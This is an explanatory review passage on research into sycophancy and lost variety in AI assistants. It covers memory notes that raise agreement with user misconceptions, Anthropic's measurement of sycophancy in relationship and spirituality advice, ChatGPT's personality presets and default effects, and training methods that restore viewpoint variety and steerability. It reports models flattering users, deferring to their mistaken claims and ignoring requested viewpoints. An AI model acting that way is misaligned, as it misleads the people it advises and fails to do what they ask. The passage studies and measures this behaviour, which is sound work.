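Commercial memory systems usually store short notes and retrieve them later. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of such memories, identifies three ways they lead to sycophancy. The model can repeat a belief the user once stated, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to expertise the user once claimed.

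Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether the note-taking itself does harm. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, asked a model a related question, and counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the misconception favoured. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. With notes from three commercial memory systems, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time. The rates on science and medical questions were far lower, at 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes.

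The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection to it. With one system, Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user (43.7%) or criticised the mistake (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had gone on to admit the mistake. Memory gives the user's past statements more influence, which can also help. When a user had been right and the model wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas.

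Bensal and colleagues also measured the effect of the notes separately from that of the wording that introduced them. Replacing the conversation with notes multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral ones. Using a memory system's prompt multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31. Jain and colleagues were therefore probably right that the instruction matters, but the notes matter more. Sycophancy fell when the researchers also stored the assistant's side of the conversation, or stored a summary of the whole exchange. Developers can make either change without retraining the model.

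After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The three teams later found an effect in most of the models they tested, but none of them tested ChatGPT's own memory. Users supply the details that memory stores, and many may like an assistant that remembers them. The teams did not ask whether users want those details to change the assistant's judgment of who was in the wrong.

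### What Anthropic found in personal conversations

The memory experiments used questions that researchers had prepared. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks at ordinary use. The company sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model used as an automatic grader judged 9% of these sycophantic. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the 38,000 conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

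Anthropic points to pressure from users as an explanation for Claude's sycophancy. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without.

However, those figures can't explain much of the difference between topics. If pushback raises the rate from 9% to 18% in every topic, six more conversations in a hundred with pushback would add only about half a percentage point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else about them matters more, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the grader checked whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that check if nobody challenges it.

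Anthropic then changed the training. It identified the ways people push back, wrote artificial relationship scenarios around them, and had Claude give two responses to each. Another copy of Claude graded the responses against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the next models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas. Many other things had changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed.

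The test conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. OpenAI had used the same kind of click as a reward. Anthropic instead used it to find conversations to test, and judged the answers by its own principles. The click alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model becomes more agreeable. Anthropic's method has a different weakness as evidence about demand, because it replaces users' judgments with the developer's. The study also did not measure whether people liked the less sycophantic model.

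### Presets, defaults and what people leave alone

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. By December 2026 ChatGPT had seven presets: default, professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient and cynical. InternetUA's *ChatGPT можна налаштувати під себе* (2026) also lists four separate controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. Users can also write their own instructions.

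None of these controls is labelled as changing how much the model agrees with the user. They change the tone of an answer, and a model can endorse a bad plan in a cynical tone as easily as in a friendly one. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people trusted a chatbot more when it shifted towards their opinion in a neutral tone, which is a reason to check whether the controls also affect agreement. Sending the same set of disputes through all seven presets would show whether "candid" makes ChatGPT more willing to say the user was wrong.

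There seems to be no published count of how many people change the settings. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) asserts that most people have never opened them, and *How to get better results from ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) was still introducing them to readers in December. Both are consistent with low use, but they are advice columns and offer only an impression.

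If few people open the settings, their staying with the default is very weak evidence of what they prefer. Suppose 60% of users would prefer a blunter style, but only 5% ever look at the menu, and everyone who looks picks what they like. Then 97% of users will stay on the default. If only 10% preferred the blunter style, 99.5% would stay, so in both cases the company would see almost everyone keep the default.

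People also stay with a default because they assume the company chose it for good reasons, or because the gain from changing it isn't worth the effort. Asking for something every time takes effort too. Late in 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless they asked it to. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less. These users had noticed the default OpenAI set, but users probably don't notice most defaults.

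A company could measure how much a default affects which style people use by assigning the default at random. Suppose it starts half its new users on a warm style and half on a blunt one, and a month later 97% of the first group still have the warm style and 96% of the second still have the blunt one. Together, these figures show that most people kept whichever style they were given, though either figure alone would look like overwhelming approval of that style.

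The few users who switched are more informative. In this example, 3% moved from warm to blunt and 4% from blunt to warm. If equal shares of both groups considered changing, about 7% of users made a real choice, and they favoured the warm style by four to three. But people who explore menus may not be typical. To learn what the other 93% prefer, the company would have to show them both styles when they first open the product, with neither preselected, and make them pick.

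## Testing a cause by changing it, and whether users can ask for something else

Training stages differ in several ways at once, so a drop in variety between two checkpoints doesn't show which difference caused it. An intervention changes one suspected cause, holds everything else fixed and measures the behaviour again. Blank and colleagues used this method to study sycophancy by swapping the labels in Olmo 3's preference data. Jang and colleagues used it to study variety by adding different amounts of the weight changes from post-training to a base model. In Qwen2.5, the error in following a requested distribution rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them and 0.519 with the changes scaled to 125%, and because the prompt stayed the same, the weights must have caused the rise.

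Interventions can mislead too. A remedy that works at one stage does not prove that the fault began there. Glasses correct poor eyesight, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. A laboratory experiment that produces a fault shows that a kind of training can cause it, but not that it did so in a commercial product.

### Training models to take one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, then checked whether the models could still take the other side on request. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The questions cover six such cultural dimensions, including individual choice against duty to a group. For each dimension,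 they trained one copy of each model to favour one side and another copy to favour the other, which made 12 runs per model. They kept just over half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

They measured two kinds of narrowing. The first is default collapse, where a model's answers concentrate on one viewpoint when the user hasn't asked for any. The second is loss of steerability, which is how well the model adopts a viewpoint on request. A question counted as steerable only if the model could take both sides when asked. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1, before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one side's answers. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

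| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows a requested side in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The trained models picked their own side almost every time, even though the request defined any answer inconsistent with the stated principle as wrong and put this rule above every other consideration. They did the same on questions about work and family, although no training question had covered either topic.

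Default collapse and loss of steerability don't always go together. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every level of optimisation pressure they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. A user would see little difference between these models until they asked for the other side. The developer chooses β, and so partly decides whether users can get anything but the default.

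The researchers also used RLHF to test the effect of conflicting preferences in the training data. They reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. At the highest optimisation pressure, the model still matched the majority preference by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous data (92%). The reward model had learned to score the majority's preferred answer higher on nearly every question, so the minority preference had almost disappeared before optimisation began. With a 55 to 45 split, the reward models scored the majority's preferred answer higher on only about two-thirds of new questions, and the rate at which the model matched the majority by default reached 70%.

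### Unable or unwilling

A model could fail to take the requested side because it can't identify which answer fits, or because it can identify it but doesn't give it. To separate these failures, Dierking and colleagues described a viewpoint and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Where the model failed this test, it rarely took both sides on request. Cases where it recognised the right answers but didn't give them were much less common.

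The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, without asking them to adopt a viewpoint. After a few updates, the models could take either side again, and they mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the other viewpoint hard to reach but had not erased it.

Recognition may be only part of the explanation. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. On a separate set of American political questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33%, yet steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The collapsed models had also kept more of their ability to take the requested side than the multiple-choice results suggest. When they wrote in their own words and the prompt asked for the side they had been trained against, their answers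 averaged 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the request.

The repair also made the models less reliable. After recognition training, only 87% of the free-text answers were usable on average, and in one of the 12 runs only 21% were.

### What it means to keep using a default

If asking for something else no longer works, continued use of the default is not a free choice. Someone who asks for an answer that puts the group first, gets an individualist one and keeps using the model will look in the company's records much like someone who wanted the individualist answer. Before citing continued use as evidence of preference, a company should check that its model can do what dissatisfied users ask.

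Commercial assistants have not lost nearly this much steerability. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on a single one-sided signal, whereas real post-training combines many aims. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got a wider range of values from a model by asking for it, and Naveed and Fain made GPT-5.4-mini less sycophantic with instructions alone. But those researchers knew what to ask for, and a user who has only seen one kind of answer may not realise there is another to request.

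### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it to get around the typicality bias they had found in raters' choices. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most familiar joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes similar to the distribution the base model learned.

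One study compared three ways of getting 30 answers to each prompt: asking for one answer at a time, a list of five, or a list of five with probabilities. In the table, variety is 100 × (1 − mean embedding similarity), averaged over several models. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
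|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list alone produced between 59% and 89% of the gain on the embedding measure. Asking for probabilities made more difference to people's ratings of poems and stories. It may add nothing on factual questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain list and 93.8% with probabilities.

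Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used Verbalized Sampling to examine training stages. The base model behind the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 45.4 for variety on poems. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30 from SFT onwards. DPO therefore made responses to ordinary requests less varied, but the model could still write more varied poems when asked differently. The remaining gap of about 15 points from the base model may be variety that SFT removed, or it may include base-model poems that were varied because they were bad.

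A list is an easier test of variety than a series of separate answers, because the earlier items are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. A list of five different jokes shows that the model can produce five jokes, but someone who asks for one joke will probably still get the one the model produces most often.

Jang and colleagues found the same gap between what a model can describe and what it does. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. It could state the correct proportions, but these were in the prompt, so it may only have been copying them.

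The test on 100 American survey questions is more convincing because the prompt did not contain the answer. When GPT-4o played 100 different people one at a time, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When it estimated the distribution of answers directly, the error was 22%. Estimating was also more accurate on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst (34% against 49%). The model had learned something about the range of public opinion that its individual answers did not show.

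Asking for a list of answers, with or without probabilities, lowered the average quality of the creative writing, especially in smaller models. In larger models, having the model reason first or asking for the answers over several turns avoided the drop.

### Why sampling settings recover less

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. The results for Verbalized Sampling seem to contradict this, but Karouzos and colleagues tested a different change. They suppressed Olmo 3's written reasoning and found that its answers stayed alike, but they were still asking it for one answer. Verbalized Sampling changes the request so that a good response has to contain several answers.

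Raising the temperature, the setting that makes unlikely text more likely, also leaves the request unchanged. Jang and colleagues calculated how high it would have to be to produce a 70 to 30 split between two answers. On some of their tests, GPT-4o's most likely answer led the next by 14 units of log-probability. A 70 to 30 split corresponds to a lead of log(70/30), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be 14/0.85, or about 16.5. The highest setting OpenAI allows is 2.

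A higher limit would not solve the problem for longer answers, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. In the 14 models they studied, a few good continuations typically have most of the probability at each step, and the other good ones are scattered through a long tail of bad ones. Raising the temperature makes both the good and bad continuations in the tail more likely, and cutting off the tail removes both. The losses compound as the answer gets longer. For example, a cutoff that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps keeps only about 12% of the good answers (0.9^20).

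The researchers tested whether good alternatives were still available to the model. A judge model labelled possible continuations as valid or invalid, and a filter restricted the model to the valid ones for the first two tokens. This raised the variety of the finished answers to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff that kept at least 80% of answers valid, and 0.25 with no cutoff. When a Llama model was asked to name an American state, the valid options all ranked above the invalid ones, so a filter given only the number of valid options at each step could achieve full variety without any mistakes.

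A model can give many good answers such low probabilities that users almost never see them. Sampling settings can't separate these answers from bad ones, but asking for a list makes the good ones likely. This also explains why Zhang, Yu and colleagues got more variety by combining Verbalized Sampling with a higher temperature than by using either alone.

Changing a model's weights can restore variety that prompting does not. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) took post-trained models from three families and restored some of their layers to base-model weights. Even when every model was given Verbalized Sampling prompts, the partly restored models gave the most varied answers, and their accuracy remained high. Restoring the same number of layers at the very beginning or end of the network worked less well, so the loss of variety was not spread evenly through the weights.

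### Separating variety from loyalty to the starting model

Soft Preference Learning changes the training objective itself. Slocum and colleagues start from the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, and split it into two parts:

KL(π‖π_0) = H(π, π_0) − H(π)

H(π) is entropy, which measures how widely the new model spreads its answers. H(π, π_0) is cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely those answers were for the starting model. Ordinary preference optimisation gives both parts the same weight, 1/β. Soft Preference Learning multiplies the weight on entropy by T, which makes the ideal model

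π_soft(y) ∝ π*(y)^(1/T)

where π* is the ideal model under the ordinary objective. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer, the starting model gives it half the time, and β = 10. The ordinary ideal model gives that answer 88% of the time. Setting T = 2 reduces this to 73%, and T = 10 brings it back to the raters' own 55%.

In Soft Preference Learning, T works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Soft Preference Learning keeps whole answers in the same order of probability, so the best remain the most likely.

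Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and compared the results using three measures of variety and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. In six of those pairings, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as variety rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

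The extra variety helped on the hardest school maths problems, where Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than ordinary DPO when given 128 attempts at each. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. Someone who wants one reliable answer may therefore be better off with a less varied model.

This intervention shows that the objective affects variety, but it does not show that preference optimisation had removed variety. Raising T also weakens habits that the model had before this stage. Suppose raters are indifferent between two answers, and SFT has left the model giving one of them 90% of the time. Ordinary preference optimisation would leave that figure unchanged, but T = 2 would lower it to 75%, increasing variety even though preference optimisation had not reduced it.

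### Choosing how often each viewpoint appears

Soft Preference Learning spreads answers out without regard to what they say. Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer choose how often each viewpoint should appear. Their objective adds a second penalty, with strength 1/η, for departing from a target distribution q. If p(s) is the share of answers that ordinary RLHF would give to viewpoint s, the ideal new share is

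p_new(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = β/(β + η)

Suppose RLHF would favour one viewpoint by 98 to 2 and the target is an even split. If η equals β, the new split is about 88 to 12. If η is a ninth of β, it is about 60 to 40. Answers that express the same viewpoint keep their relative probabilities, so the developer can keep what training taught the model about writing good answers.

The method, called stance-distribution matching, uses other models as judges. One judge decides whether a question involves the chosen dimension, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Training then rewards answers from underrepresented parts of the scale.

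In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model, the researchers rewarded the competitive side of one dimension while asking for a balance of views on authority. The model's default rose from 43% to 97% competitive. Its views on authority also moved closer to the target, and the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In another run, where the reward and the target partly conflicted, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67.

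Optimising strongly for one quality therefore doesn't have to narrow everything else. The test could not distinguish lost variety from hidden variety, because it shaped the model's views during training and did not try to recover them afterwards. It also balanced viewpoints across all the relevant questions together, so a model could meet the target by always deferring to authority on some questions and always challenging it on others. A user who asked one of those questions repeatedly would see no variety. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

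A developer using this method has to decide which mixture is right, such as an even split or the proportions in some population. Raters' comparisons aren't enough to determine this.

### Teaching a model human proportions

Plain fine-tuning on human answers can also change how varied a model's answers are. Skobelev and colleagues used it to bring four small models close to human variety on survey questions, but training on too few examples could reduce variety. On the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, a small training set cut Qwen3.5-2B's effective number of choices by more than half.

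They show mathematically why too few examples can narrow a model even when its imitation is accurate on average. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. A model trained on one small sample might learn an 80 to 20 split, and a model trained on another might learn 20 to 80. The two models average to an even split, but two answers from either one will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for people. Training on more examples reduces these chance imbalances.

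The new examples could have taught the models the human proportions from scratch, so the recovery doesn't show that the variety had been hidden. The task was also narrow, because the models picked from a list of options while playing a described kind of person. That is very different from writing a story or advising someone about a quarrel.

Developers may also be able to train for variety without giving up quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards different answers only if they pass a quality threshold, so the model can't earn the reward by switching language or going off topic. Compared with the starting model, variety rose by 29.1% and scores on general ability tests rose by 22.4%, though some of the gain in ability may have come from the extra training itself.
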